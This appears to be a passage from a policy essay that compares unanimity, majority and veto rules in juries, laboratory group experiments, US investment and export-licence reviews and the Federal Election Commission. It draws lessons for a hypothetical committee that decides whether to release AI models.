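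In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington examined what the extra discussion consists of. They recruited 828 people from Massachusetts jury pools, formed 69 juries of twelve and showed each a three-hour film of a re-enacted murder trial. A third of the juries needed all twelve votes for a verdict, a third needed ten and a third needed eight.

The unanimous juries deliberated for about 138 minutes on average, against 103 minutes for those that needed ten votes and 75 for those that needed eight. They discussed the evidence and the law more thoroughly, and members of small minorities participated more. Juries that needed only eight or ten votes tended to stop soon after they had them. Some of those juries returned a verdict of first-degree murder, which the researchers considered legally wrong on the evidence in the film, while none of the unanimous juries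 did. The unanimous juries were also more likely to end without a verdict. The study used only one case, though, and the mock juries' verdicts could not send anyone to prison.

Real trials give a better idea of how often juries hang. The Chicago Jury Project, which Harry Kalven helped to lead from 1953, found that about 5.6% of juries hung where the law required unanimity and about 3.1% where it accepted a majority verdict. Unanimity raised the rate substantially, but about nineteen in twenty of the juries that needed it still agreed. A committee that needs more than a bare majority will sometimes fail to decide, even if its rules let it outvote dissenters.

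It is less clear how often the longer discussion changes the result. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine et al., 2001) reviewed 206 studies of juries and found that the side with a majority on the first ballot won more than 90% of the time. Unanimity would then mainly help in a small minority of cases, though it might also affect the quality of the reasons a jury could give for its verdict. For a release committee, a few extra hours of discussion could still be justified if those cases include a model that should have been stopped.

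A lower voting threshold can also change how the majority treats members whose votes it no longer needs. *Inside the Jury* showed this only with filmed actors and volunteer jurors, but *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (2005) draws on recordings of 50 real civil juries in Arizona, where a verdict needed six of eight votes. Once they had six votes, some majorities stopped trying to persuade the remaining jurors or answer their points. If Erin's colleagues did the same on a committee that needed four of five votes, they would lose the benefit of her objection even when she was right.

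But some members of a unanimous group may privately disagree with its decision. When researchers asked jurors in felony cases how they would have decided as a "one-person jury", more than a third gave a different answer from their jury. Some of them had hung the jury, while others had gone along with a verdict they privately opposed. A minister who receives a unanimous recommendation from five officials should probably not assume that each of them would have made it alone.

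People go along partly because they do not want to be the person who prevents a decision. Davenport and Winet (2022), in *Pivotal voting*, studied criminal cases in Louisiana, where ten of twelve votes used to be enough to convict. They found a sharp jump in the pattern of votes at the point where one more vote turned a hung jury into a conviction. In their experiments, people whose votes could tip a group into punishing somebody were more likely to vote for punishment than people whose votes could not, even when both knew how the others had voted. Observers also held people who blocked a decision more responsible for the outcome than those who went along.

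A voter who dislikes indecision may approve a model that she still thinks is unsafe, whereas a strategic voter is reassured by her colleagues' approvals. The effect should be strongest when only one objector is left, which is when a consensus rule is meant to give protection. The default outcome probably matters too, because an objector has less reason to feel that she has made the committee fail if everyone regards "no release for now" as a normal decision.

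The order of discussion may also affect whether a group gets stuck. *Why do juries hang?* compares juries that reached a verdict with juries that did not. Members of hung juries reported taking their first vote earlier, on average within ten minutes of starting, and they were less likely to have begun with a large majority. Doubts about whether the law was fair also made a hung jury more likely. An early vote may commit people to positions before they have heard the evidence discussed. But jurors who see that they disagree strongly may call for a vote sooner, so the comparison does not prove that early voting causes deadlock. Asking five reviewers to go through their test results before anybody says "approve" or "reject" is still worth trying because it takes little effort.

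### Student central bankers

The closest laboratory comparison of unanimity and majority rule comes from economists concerned with interest rates. Alan Blinder left his post as vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve thinking that committees were slow and needed a leader. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, Blinder and Morgan (2000, published in 2005) tested whether groups are slower than individuals, and whether a unanimity rule makes them slower still.

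In their simpler experiment, 100 people, mostly Princeton undergraduates, watched a computer draw balls from an electronic urn. The urn started half red and half blue. At a random point in the first ten draws it became 70% red or 70% blue, and the players had to say which. They earned 60 points for a correct guess and lost one point for each draw they waited after the change. They played alone and in groups of five. The groups played 30 rounds under majority rule and 30 under unanimity. The experimenter acted on a group's instruction only once at least three members agreed on it under majority rule, or all five under unanimity.

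The other experiment used the same design with a small model of the economy. Another 20 groups of five set an interest rate for 20 simulated quarters, trying to keep unemployment at 5% and inflation at 2%. At some point a change in government spending, or something similar, permanently shifted demand, and the players had to notice and respond. Each group played ten rounds under each rule.

| Result for groups | Majority | Unanimity |
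|---|---|---|
| Urn: correct guesses | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| Urn: average draws between the change and the guess | 6.85 | 6.34 |
| Economy: average score out of 100 | 88.0 | 88.6 |
| Economy: average quarters before the first rate change | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The only statistically significant difference in the table is that unanimous groups needed slightly fewer draws in the urn game. Under both rules, groups beat individuals by about 3.5% in each experiment, without waiting for more information. Blinder and Morgan noticed that an onlooker could hardly tell which rule a group was using. Once three or four members agreed, the others almost always joined them at once, and one group unanimously agreed to decide by majority vote.

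Blinder and Morgan measured delay by how much new data a group wanted before acting. They did not time the discussions, so their results need not contradict those from the mock juries, where unanimity took nearly twice as long as an eight-vote rule. They were fairly sure that groups took more time than individuals. That extra time hardly matters to a central bank that meets on fixed dates, but it matters more to a company waiting to release a model. Even then, a day of extra discussion is much less of a problem than another month of tests.

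A more important limitation is that all five players saw the same balls on the same screen, so the groups had no private evidence to combine. They resembled five reviewers reading one test report, the case in the previous section where the voting rule makes little difference. The players could still interpret the draws differently, which is presumably why groups did better than individuals. But the experiment provides only weak evidence about committees whose members have separate information.

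The players also had little to gain from being stubborn. Everyone in a group received the same score, so a member who held out for no reason lowered her own pay along with everyone else's. The amounts were tiny, since 500 points were worth a dollar and each extra draw cost a player a fifth of a cent. In almost 4,200 plays by individuals and groups, players reached the limit of 40 draws only five times, so anything like deadlock was extremely rare, even though these unanimous groups had no chair.

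### Groups with and without a leader

*Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008) reports a later experiment on whether a designated leader helps a group. 252 Berkeley undergraduates, in groups of four or eight, played the same game with the simulated economy. Each student played 12 rounds alone and then 12 with the group. The group had a leader in 22 of the 42 sessions.

The leader was the student with the highest score in the solo rounds, on average 10.8 points above the others. Blinder and Morgan had this student report the group's decision, paid them double for the group's score, and gave them a casting vote in a tie. They chose groups with an even number of members so that ties could happen.

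Groups again scored much higher than individuals, averaging 86.6 against 81.1. But after adjusting for members' skill, groups with a leader scored 0.16 points lower than groups without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error is about 1.5 points either way, so the experiment rules out a large benefit from this kind of leader but not a small one. Leaders also did not make groups significantly faster or more likely to move the interest rate in the right direction. The average skill of a group's members predicted its score better than its leader's skill did.

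Group size also made little difference. Groups of eight scored about 1.3 points higher than groups of four after the same adjustment, apparently because they changed the interest rate slightly less often, but the difference was only weakly significant. This result gives no sign that a somewhat larger committee is much worse at this sort of problem, and little reason to add members.

This experiment is the most direct test of whether a committee needs a chair, but it is a less direct test for committees that work by consensus, because both the led and the leaderless groups decided by majority. Ties were rare, so leaders seldom got to use the casting vote. There were also no objections to overrule, so leaders never had to deal with a single member blocking everyone else. The earlier experiment required agreement, but none of its groups had a designated leader. Neither study compared consensus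 groups with and without a chair.

Blinder and Morgan acknowledged limits to their result. They had chosen leaders for skill at the game, not at running a meeting. Some of those leaders may have been passive, and someone may have taken charge informally in the groups without a leader. Leaders also had only ninety minutes to earn the respect of seven strangers. The game had no crises, when Blinder and Morgan thought a leader might matter more.

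Real monetary policy committees all have a leader, but the leader's power varies widely. Blinder and Morgan describe Alan Greenspan as coming close to dictating the Federal Reserve's decisions, and cite an estimate that the views of an earlier chairman, Arthur Burns, carried about as much weight as those of all the other members combined. At the Bank of England, Mervyn King let himself be outvoted, partly to show that the committee did decide by majority. So although every committee has a chair, this is only weak evidence that committees need a powerful one. A committee may need a chair to set the agenda, explain the decision and answer for it, but these tasks would not improve a group's score in a laboratory experiment.

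### Members who want different things

These experiments differ most from a release committee in who loses from delay. In Blinder and Morgan's games, delay lowered everyone's pay. If Erin blocks a model for a month, the developer and its customers bear most of the loss, while Erin may gain time, influence or protection from blame. Goeree and Yariv did include conflicting interests, and free discussion still helped. But their subjects disagreed over which answer they preferred and did not have to divide up money, staff or authority over future models. A hold-out like Dan wants those things, and the committee cannot settle whether he should get them by learning more about the model's safety.

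Members of real committees also answer to people outside the committee. A student in an experiment loses nothing by changing her mind after hearing a good argument, but an official may have instructions from her department and have to explain her decision to a superior. That can make her harder to persuade. It can also make her easier to silence when her organisation's leaders want to go ahead, as happened before one of NASA's launches.

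Expecting to work together for years could make officials more or less willing to give way. They can trade favours, so that Carla gives way on one model because Erin gave way on the last. They can also build reputations for toughness that help them only after many meetings. The students mostly did not know each other beforehand and parted within about two hours, so neither pattern had time to develop.

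Feedback also differs. The players learned their score after every round, so a group could find out that it had been too hasty or too slow. A release committee may learn fairly soon that it approved something dangerous, but if it blocks a model, it will often never find out whether the model was safe. It could therefore keep blocking too many safe models for years without realizing it.

Because of these differences, the lack of deadlock in the laboratory is much less reassuring than it might seem from the finding that leadership had no effect. Blinder and Morgan's groups hardly ever got stuck, so a chair who could set deadlines, settle a dispute or pass it to a higher official would have had almost nothing to do.

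## US reviews of foreign investment and export licences

US agencies sometimes fail to agree in joint reviews, and two of these reviews resolve disagreements differently. When a foreign company wants to buy an American one, nine agencies try to agree on whether to allow it. If they can't, the President decides. When agencies disagree about whether to let a company export sensitive technology, an official at the Commerce Department decides, and any agency that objects has five days to appeal.

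### How the investment committee decides

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews whether foreign investments in American businesses threaten national security. The Treasury chairs it. The other permanent members are the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. The Department of Agriculture joins for deals that involve farming.

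Most companies file voluntarily. They can usually complete a deal without telling CFIUS, but the committee can open a review afterwards, and the President can order the buyer to sell. Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, neither the committee nor the President will reopen it except in special circumstances, such as a false statement by the companies. Companies therefore want a clearance, and gain little if the committee fails to decide.

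The committee has 45 days for a review and can spend another 45 on an investigation. It can add 15 more in "extraordinary circumstances", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*. If a case goes to the President, he has 15 days to announce a decision.

*Executive Order 13456* (2008) sets the rules for disagreement within the committee. A single member can force an investigation by telling the chair that it believes the deal threatens national security and that nothing has yet removed the threat. If the committee cannot decide whether to recommend that the President stop the deal, it must send him the case. The Treasury secretary acts and speaks for the committee after consulting it, and chooses which agency leads on each case. But the order does not give the secretary a casting vote or the power to overrule an objection.

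The order contains no voting rule and does not use the word "consensus". In practice the committee decides by consensus, and its duty to refer unresolved cases encourages this. According to Linklaters' *Biden Blocks Nippon Steel-US Steel* (2025), CFIUS works very hard to agree on each deal because it must otherwise hand the matter to the President.

One agency's objection can therefore delay clearance and take the decision away from the committee, but only the President can prohibit the deal. The agencies that support the deal can't clear it over the objection, even if the chair is among them.

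CFIUS publishes figures on its full filings, called notices, in its annual report to Congress.

| Notices | 2025 | 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 207 | 2,263 |
| Investigated | 114 (55%) | 1,261 (56%) |
| Withdrawn by the companies | 61 (29%) | 555 (25%) |
| Decided by the President | 2 (1%) | 9 (0.4%) |

Very few cases reach the President, but the agencies do not always agree at once. About half of the 2025 investigations ended with the companies withdrawing their notice, usually after CFIUS had told them that the deal posed a risk and they wanted more time to consider the committee's conditions. In 51 of the 61 withdrawals, the companies filed again, which started a new 45-day review. In seven others, they abandoned the deal because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or because they rejected the ones it proposed. More deals ended because CFIUS would not clear them than because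 the President prohibited them.

Clifford Chance (2026), another law firm, warns that repeat filings also make conditions and blocked deals look rarer than they are. In 2025, 37 of the 207 notices were repeat filings for deals already filed that year, so the notices covered at most 170 deals. CFIUS cleared 15 of these deals after reaching an agreement on conditions, which is about 9% of deals but 7% of notices.

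Waiting times are also hard to interpret. The median case that closed during an investigation took 91 days, so at least half of these cases used essentially all the time available. That figure excludes time spent on any earlier filing of the same deal, as well as days when parts of the government had no funding, which paused deadlines for more than 120 days in total. But CFIUS cleared about two-thirds of all cases, including those filed on a shorter form called a declaration, within the first 30 or 45 days.

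### How conditions win agreement

A mitigation agreement is a contract in which the companies accept conditions that reduce a security risk. They might withhold certain technical information from the foreign owner, store data only in the United States, appoint a government-approved security officer, or promise to keep supplying a government customer. At least one agency then monitors the companies, often with outside auditors.

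For example, a foreign company might want to buy an American maker of navigation sensors. The Defense Department might worry that designs will leak, and the Energy Department might worry that its laboratories will lose a supplier. If the buyer puts the designs on a separate network and guarantees supplies for ten years, both agencies may drop their objections without the other seven agencies giving up anything.

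This differs from the bargaining that Buchanan and Tullock described, in which members of a group pay each other for their votes, because here the buyer pays and is not a member of the group. How much the buyer will pay depends partly on what it expects the President to do. If the deal is worth $500 million to the buyer and there is a 20% chance that the President would block it, the buyer should accept conditions costing up to about $100 million to avoid a referral. An objecting agency also has a reason to settle, because it would have an 80% chance of losing if the case went to the President.

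The bargaining fails if everyone knows that the President will block the deal. The buyer would then accept almost any conditions that left it some profit, but an agency that wants to stop the deal gains nothing by agreeing to them.

Agencies may ask for more than they need because the company bears the cost. Their colleagues also bear none of it, so they have little reason to refuse, especially if doing so would leave the objection in place. The 2008 order contains some safeguards against this. An agency that wants conditions must first describe the risk in writing and explain which measures are reasonably necessary, and the committee must approve them before anyone proposes them to the companies. The conditions may address only risks from that deal that other laws do not adequately cover.

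The order also forbids an agency from holding out for concessions on matters it handles under its other powers. The Commerce Department, for example, could not offer to drop its objection to a purchase if the buyer settled an unrelated export case. Outsiders can't easily check whether agencies obey this rule, because the law keeps the companies' filings confidential and CFIUS rarely discusses individual cases.

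### Nippon Steel's bid for US Steel

In December 2023 the Japanese company Nippon Steel announced that it would buy US Steel for $14.9 billion. CFIUS received notice of the deal on 14 March 2024, the same day President Biden publicly declared that US Steel should remain American-owned. The committee's members therefore knew from the start that Biden would probably block the deal if they failed to agree.

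At the end of August, CFIUS sent Nippon Steel and US Steel a 17-page letter about the risks of Nippon's bid for US Steel. Alper (2024) reported in *US fears Nippon bid for US Steel could hit vital steel supplies* that the committee feared a reduced supply of steel for transport, construction and farming. The committee also thought US Steel would be less likely to ask for import tariffs if a Japanese company owned it.

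US Steel and Nippon Steel offered to keep the headquarters in Pittsburgh, give American citizens a majority on the board, maintain production capacity and stop Nippon Steel from interfering in decisions about trade cases. By mid-December they had held four meetings and three calls with CFIUS and proposed three agreements, according to a letter from the committee reported by Reuters. In the letter, the committee described its agencies as still divided. In their *Petition for Review* (2025), the companies complain that CFIUS staff had no authority from their superiors to discuss the proposed terms. They wrote the petition to overturn the eventual decision, so it gives only their side.

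On 23 December 2024, its deadline, CFIUS told the companies that it had not reached consensus and referred the deal to Biden. *Biden will decide whether US Steel can be sold to a Japanese company* (Boak, Levy and Khalil, 2024) cites an official who said some agencies doubted whether the purchase created any security risk. The companies believed that the Departments of Defense, State and the Treasury had accepted the proposed agreement, while Katherine Tai, the US Trade Representative, led the opposition. Linklaters cites press reports that the energy secretary also objected and that the Justice Department did not. Nobody has published the agencies' full positions.

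A week later, the companies offered CFIUS a ten-year veto over cuts in US Steel's capacity. Linklaters considers this their most relevant offer, but the time limit reduced its value to officials worried about the long-term survival of American steelmaking. The offer also came after the committee had sent its report.

Biden prohibited Nippon Steel's acquisition of U.S. Steel on 3 January 2025. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (2025) gave the companies 30 days to abandon the deal. Biden argued in *Statement on the President's Order Regarding the Proposed Acquisition* (2025) that national security and reliable supply chains depend on a strong, domestically owned steel industry.

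Tai's reported objection helped prevent clearance, but it would not have stopped the deal under a President who favoured it. Three of the largest departments, including the chair's own, reportedly supported the deal, but their support did not save it. If the objectors had given way, CFIUS could have cleared the deal, and Biden would normally have had no decision to make. Trade experts made this point to S&P Global, and some feared that the case would damage the committee's legitimacy.

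I would be a mistake to treat the committee as fully independent of the President, though.

The committee's members served in Biden's administration, and it would have been surprising if they had unanimously cleared a deal he had publicly opposed. The Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, had publicly accepted his view soon after the review began. The companies allege that Tai, too, was acting for the White House. Linklaters notes that Biden made the decision two months after the election, which partly undercuts the charge of electoral politics.

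In April 2025 President Trump ordered a new review. The White House's *Review of Proposed United States Steel Corporation Acquisition* gave CFIUS 45 days to advise him on whether the companies' proposals were sufficient, and required each agency's position and reasons. The agencies disagreed again. According to TribLive's *National security panel split on risks of U.S. Steel deal*, a White House official said most agencies thought conditions could probably address any risks. This time the minority could not delay the decision, because the case was already before the President and the committee only had to report its members' views.

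In a White House order on 13 June, Trump made the prohibition conditional, so that the companies could complete the deal only if they signed a national security agreement with the government. The law firm Cravath notes that Trump kept Biden's finding that the purchase might threaten national security, but found that conditions could adequately reduce the threat. The agreement included large new investments and rules on how the companies would govern US Steel, according to the National Law Review. The deal closed on 18 June, 15 months after the companies had notified CFIUS.

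Two Presidents made opposite decisions after the agencies had split in much the same way. Even a prohibition was not final. Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* treats the reopening of a closed review as new.

### The appeal ladder for export licences

American companies need a licence to export some goods, software and technology with military uses. The Commerce Department issues these licences and also imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. The White House's *Executive Order 12981* (1995) sets out what happens when other agencies disagree about an application. Congress endorsed the procedure in the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* (2018).

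| Step | Who acts | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Check the application and refer it | Commerce | 9 |
| Recommend approval or denial | Each reviewing agency | 30 |
| Decide a disputed application | Chair of the Operating Committee | 14 |
| Appeal | Any reviewing agency | 5 |
| Vote by majority | Assistant secretaries | 11 |
| Appeal | Any dissenting agency | 5 |
| Vote by majority | Heads of the agencies | 11 |
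| Appeal to the President | Any dissenting agency | 5 |

The steps add up to 90 days, the order's limit for settling an application or referring it to the President. The limit excludes time spent waiting for the applicant to supply missing information, checking the foreign customer, and holding some consultations with other governments, so a difficult application can take much longer.

In 1995 the agencies reviewing export licence applications were the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If the agencies disagree about an application, it goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair the commerce secretary appoints. The chair considers the agencies' recommendations and then decides alone. Under a 2018 provision of the U.S. Code, the committee may instead decide by majority vote on applications involving commercial communications satellites, the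 hottest parts of jet engines, and emerging or foundational technology.

An agency that loses can keep appealing, but it needs the support of increasingly senior officials. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal and cite its legal basis. The head of the agency must sign the next one and any appeal to the President. An agency's representative therefore cannot hold up a licence alone for long, and has five days to persuade a senior colleague to appeal.

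That requirement should discourage hold-outs and weak objections. It could also discourage a good objection if the subject is obscure or the agency's leaders are busy. A decision becomes final if nobody appeals in time, so the Operating Committee's chair has considerable influence over cases that matter to specialists but not to cabinet secretaries.

The US Steel deal might have ended the same way under these rules. A Treasury official could have cleared it with conditions, and Tai could have appealed and, even after losing both majority votes, taken the case to Biden. But he would have had to overrule most of the cabinet members on the committee, whereas CFIUS left the question open for him. The appeals process probably makes more difference in ordinary cases, which nobody wants to take to the President.

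### Silence as consent

If a reviewing agency gives no recommendation on an export licence within 30 days, the order treats it as having no objection, so an agency can't block an application by ignoring it. An agency that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the relevant law and regulations, and a recommendation to deny without these seems to count as no objection too.

An agency that does not respond is treated as consenting to whatever Commerce decides, including a refusal. This rule does not address delay by Commerce itself. The order sets deadlines for the department but gives applicants no right to enforce them in court. If Commerce misses its deadline, a company still cannot export without a licence.

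In the earlier calculations, each of the five reviewers approves 40% of unsafe AI models and 90% of safe ones, and all five must approve a release. If each reviewer also misses the deadline one time in five, whether or not the model is safe, a committee that counts silence as approval would pass 3.8% of unsafe models and 66% of safe ones. Counting silence as refusal would reduce those figures to 0.3% and 19%.

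Treating silence as consent is therefore reasonable when reviewers have enough staff to meet the deadline and a mistake is easy to correct. It is much riskier for the release of a model's weights, particularly if the most dangerous models take the longest to test, because reviewers would then be most likely to miss the deadline for the models that most needed their objections.

### Majority voting in telecommunications reviews

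Under the White House's *Executive Order 13913* (2020), a committee of the attorney general and the secretaries of defense and homeland security reviews foreign involvement in American telecommunications. It advises the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which issues the licences. The members' senior staff first try to reach consensus. If they fail, the three members decide by majority vote, and the attorney general, as chair, settles any tie. Eleven advisers, including the secretaries of state and commerce, can oppose a recommendation to deny a licence or to impose unusual conditions. Officials must then try again to reach consensus, but if they fail, the three members can override the advisers by majority vote. The chair must tell the President about such a dispute at least 15 days before the recommendation goes to the FCC, which gives the President time to intervene. The order allows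 120 days for an initial review and 90 more for a second assessment.

The earlier, informal version of this review had no official rules or timetable, and critics complained of very long delays, according to Locke Lord (2020). HWG (2020), a law firm that advises telecommunications companies, expected majority voting to reduce the risk of stalemate but increase the risk of recommendations to block licences. The reason is that all three voting members are responsible for security or law enforcement, while the economic agencies can only advise. Majority voting speeds up a committee, but the result still depends heavily on which agencies can vote.

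### Delay, conditions and expertise

Critics of the CFIUS process argue that it takes too long and gives agencies too much power to demand conditions. The repeat filings partly support the first complaint. An agency with doubts can delay a deal without opposing it outright, because an unanswered question near the deadline may lead the companies to withdraw and refile. Withdrawing is formally their choice, but the alternative may be a referral to the President.

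It is hard to know how much of the delay comes from the consensus practice, because some deals are complicated, companies change their terms, and a committee that voted by majority would still need time to investigate. The figures also do not separate disagreements among the agencies from disagreements between a united committee and the companies.

The evidence on excessive conditions is weaker still. The number of mitigation agreements fell in 2025, which the law firm Pillsbury links partly to the lapses in funding and partly to the Trump administration's policy of speeding up investment. If policy can reduce the number of agreements while the consensus practice stays the same, consensus alone does not determine how many conditions agencies demand. A count of agreements also cannot show whether each condition was necessary.

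In the US Steel case, critics complained that agencies refused to bargain over conditions. Fourteen former officials, including a former head of the Defense Department's CFIUS work, made this argument in Wilk Auslander's *Brief of Former National Security and Law Enforcement Officials as Amicus Curiae* (2025), which supported the companies. They wrote that the committee had abandoned the usual give and take, and that they had never seen a President block a deal on such inadequate grounds.

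The main defence of consensus is that each agency knows things the others do not. The Energy Department may be the only one to realise that a small company is the sole supplier of a part for its laboratories. Under consensus, the other eight agencies have to answer its objection or find a condition that deals with it, whereas under majority rule they could outvote it without looking into the matter. Seven agencies signed mitigation agreements for deals that CFIUS cleared in 2025, which suggests that the concerns do not all come from one or two of them.

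An agency can contribute expertise without having a veto. The director of national intelligence analyses the threat from each deal for CFIUS but has no vote. In export licensing, too, every reviewing agency makes a recommendation before anyone decides.

A veto also gives an agency as much power over subjects it knows little about as over those it knows well. Lawyers at Freshfields observe that agencies with expertise in national security had opposed the deals that were blocked earlier. In the US Steel case, the Trade Representative reportedly led the opposition and the Defense Department did not support it. Some of the committee's concerns were about tariffs, which the Trade Representative's office knew well, so this criticism is not decisive. But the office was less obviously qualified to judge whether those concerns amounted to a threat to national security.

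The two procedures also have different requirements for objectors. An agency that wants to deny an export licence must give its reasons and their legal basis within 30 days. A CFIUS member can force an investigation just by telling the chair what it believes, although the committee states that it refers a deal to the President only after analysing the risk. Under the 2008 order, an agency can object to a deal more easily than it can propose conditions that would make the deal acceptable, because only the proposal requires a written explanation of the risk.

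## The US Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the law on raising and spending money in US federal elections. Congress created it in 1974, after the Watergate scandal, and gave neither party enough seats to act alone. The FEC has nobody above it to settle a split vote, whereas CFIUS has the President. When the two parties' commissioners disagree about a complaint, the case normally ends and the accused pays nothing.

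### Six seats and four votes

The President nominates the six commissioners and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to one party, and in practice a full commission has been evenly divided. *Federal Election Commission* (Garrett, 2023) lists the actions that need four votes, including opening an investigation, approving a penalty, making a rule, going to court and issuing an advisory opinion, which is a formal answer to a question about what the law allows.

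The commissioners elect a new chair every year, with a vice-chair from a different party. The chair has one vote, like every other commissioner, and cannot break a tie.

Four of the six commissioners can act over the objections of the other two, so this is not a consensus rule. But if each party's three commissioners vote together, each group has a veto, and nothing they disagree on passes until a commissioner votes with the other party.

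The threshold stays at four votes even when seats are vacant, so with only four commissioners in office, each has a veto. Suppose each commissioner independently supports a well-founded case nine times in ten. A commission of six would approve 98% of such cases, and a commission of four only 66%.

### From a complaint to a 3–3 split

A super PAC can raise unlimited sums from donors, but it may not coordinate its advertising with a candidate. Suppose a watchdog group alleges that a candidate secretly helped a super PAC plan its advertisements. The candidate can respond to the complaint. According to *The Toothless Tiger*, an overview of the commission's problems, FEC staff then recommend either dropping the case or finding "reason to believe" that somebody broke the law. Such a finding allows a full investigation.

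The commissioners can vote on the recommendation in writing, which the FEC calls a tally vote. If that does not settle the case, they discuss it in a closed meeting, or executive session. If the staff recommend an investigation and the commissioners split 3–3, the motion fails. A commissioner may then move to dismiss the complaint, and that motion can also fail 3–3.

At this point the commission has neither accepted nor rejected the allegation. But the staff cannot investigate or agree a penalty without four votes, so the commissioners, including some who wanted to investigate, normally vote to close the file.

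Cases with split votes can stay open for years. The FEC's *Attachment H-1* (2023) lists 65 cases in which every vote on the substance was split. One of them, a complaint against Donald Trump, opened in December 2015 and closed in July 2021. By then, everything the complaint described was older than the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties in court.

Three commissioners who oppose a case can block it without persuading anyone, because proceeding takes four votes. This should also give them leverage in negotiating penalties. If three commissioners want a penalty of $100,000 and the other three would be content with none, the second group can offer $5,000 and refuse to go higher. If the first group accepts, the case would end in agreement and not be counted as a deadlock. Ravel (2017), a Democratic commissioner, accused a bloc of colleagues of using the four-vote requirement to win much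 lower penalties as well as dismissals.

It is less clear who benefits from a split on an advisory opinion. The campaign that asked gets no answer, and whether it goes ahead with its plan may depend on how cautious it is. Garrett notes that some campaign lawyers treat deadlocks as a chance to test the limits of the law, while others think a deadlock leaves the question open.

### How often the commission deadlocks

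Deadlocks were once very rare. Public Citizen's *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing* counted 2 split votes out of 612 on proposed enforcement actions in 2007, and 132 out of 386, or 34%, in 2019. The commission needed four votes to act in both years, so the voting rule alone cannot explain the increase.

The rise in split votes more likely came from new commissioners who disagreed more strongly about the law. Most of the seats changed hands in 2008, and the share of split votes rose from 10% that year to 16% the next. The Investigative Reporting Workshop attributes the splits to ideology more than party loyalty. Democratic commissioners tend to favour strict enforcement, while Republicans tend to see political spending as protected speech and want less regulation of it.

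Deadlock rates also vary by type of decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission* covers the new commissioners' first year, from 2008 to 2009. They deadlocked, always along party lines, in about 13% of enforcement cases and 17% of advisory opinions, but never on a new rule.

Deadlocks also seem concentrated in prominent cases. Of the first twelve cases on the FEC's list of 65, eleven involve presidential campaigns or groups that supported them. The accused include Jeb Bush and Trump, both Republicans, and Hillary Clinton's campaign.

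Published figures vary widely, mostly because people count different things. The table uses figures from *Supplemental Responses*, in which three Republican commissioners, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, answered questions from Congress in 2023 about cases closed over the previous four years.

| Closed enforcement cases, April 2019 to April 2023 | At least one split vote | Every vote on the substance split |
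|---|---|---|
| Cases discussed in closed meetings (451) | 64% | 14% |
| The same cases plus those settled by tally vote (619) | 47% | 10% |

All four percentages describe the same commission over the same period. A critic could say that it splits in nearly two-thirds of cases, while a defender could say that it fails to agree on anything in only a tenth of them.

The 64% figure overstates the problem. Commissioners sometimes propose motions they expect to lose, to test support or put their views on record, and then agree on something else. Some counts also include lopsided votes. In one case, a motion to dismiss lost 1–5, but the commissioners then agreed unanimously at every stage and obtained a substantial penalty. Counting any vote with fewer than four in favour as a deadlock would include that case and raise the 64% to 69%.

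But the 10% figure probably understates deadlock. If the commissioners agree to penalise a late report but split over an alleged illegal donation of $1 million, the case does not count as fully split, even though they deadlocked on the more important allegation.

Public Citizen's percentages are not comparable with either figure, because they are shares of votes and one case can involve many votes.

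### Whether the splits are a failure

Defenders of the commission argue that the disputed cases get too much attention. Hunter (2019), in *Statement of Commissioner Caroline C. Hunter*, told Congress that commissioners had settled nearly 40% of enforcement matters by tally vote since 2012, and that only the most complex and controversial ones went to a vote in a closed meeting. Over the same period, the FEC had resolved more than 900 reporting violations through administrative fines and more than 300 cases through a separate dispute-settlement programme.

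In *Supplementary Responses*, written a few months earlier when she was the Democratic chair, Weintraub (2019) argued that agreement to dismiss complaints against innocent people is "good, but hardly noteworthy". She wanted to judge the commission by the cases its own lawyers recommended pursuing, which she said her Republican colleagues reflexively refused to do.

I think Weintraub is right about which cases to look at.

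Unanimous dismissals of baseless complaints show very little about whether the FEC can act on a serious one. However, the lawyers' recommendations do not prove that anyone broke the law, and some of the commissioners who voted no may have been right. To find out, someone with no stake in the dispute would have to re-examine a sample of the split cases.

The other argument for the structure is that it prevents partisan enforcement. If the President's party had a majority on the commission, it could open investigations into its opponents just before an election, and a candidate might lose before the commission cleared them. The six-seat design makes this harder but lets more violators go unpunished. The deadlocks have protected accused people from both parties, which is some evidence that the design does what Congress intended. But they consistently favour commissioners who want less enforcement,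 whichever party the accused belongs to.

An AI release committee with equal numbers from security and economic agencies could have the same problem. Whichever side preferred the default outcome could get it by voting together, so equal seats would not make the committee neutral.

### What courts can do after a split

Someone whose complaint the FEC dismisses can sue the commission in a federal court in Washington. The court can declare the dismissal "contrary to law" and give the FEC 30 days to correct it. If the commission does not comply, the complainant can sue the accused directly. Complainants can also sue the commission if it has not acted within 120 days.

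When the commission dismisses a case after a tied vote, judges need to review its reasons, but its members did not agree on any. The courts therefore require the three commissioners who voted against proceeding to explain their votes, and treat that explanation as the commission's official reason for the dismissal.

In *Judicial Review of Deadlock Votes*, Harris discusses a 2020 case in which the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a dismissal after the commissioners split. The same court ruled in 2018 and 2021 that judges could not review a dismissal that rested on the commission's discretion over which cases to pursue. Some of its judges dissented strongly because commissioners could then protect a decision from review by adding a sentence about priorities or limited staff.

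Complainants sometimes win. In 2024 the appeals court found that the FEC had acted contrary to law when it dismissed a complaint about Clinton's 2016 campaign and Correct the Record, a super PAC that supported her. The complaint was nearly eight years old by then.

### Periods without a quorum

With fewer than four commissioners, the FEC cannot reach four votes even if they all agree. It has fallen below four commissioners four times. The first period lasted six months in 2008, the second about nine months from September 2019, and the third most of the second half of 2020.

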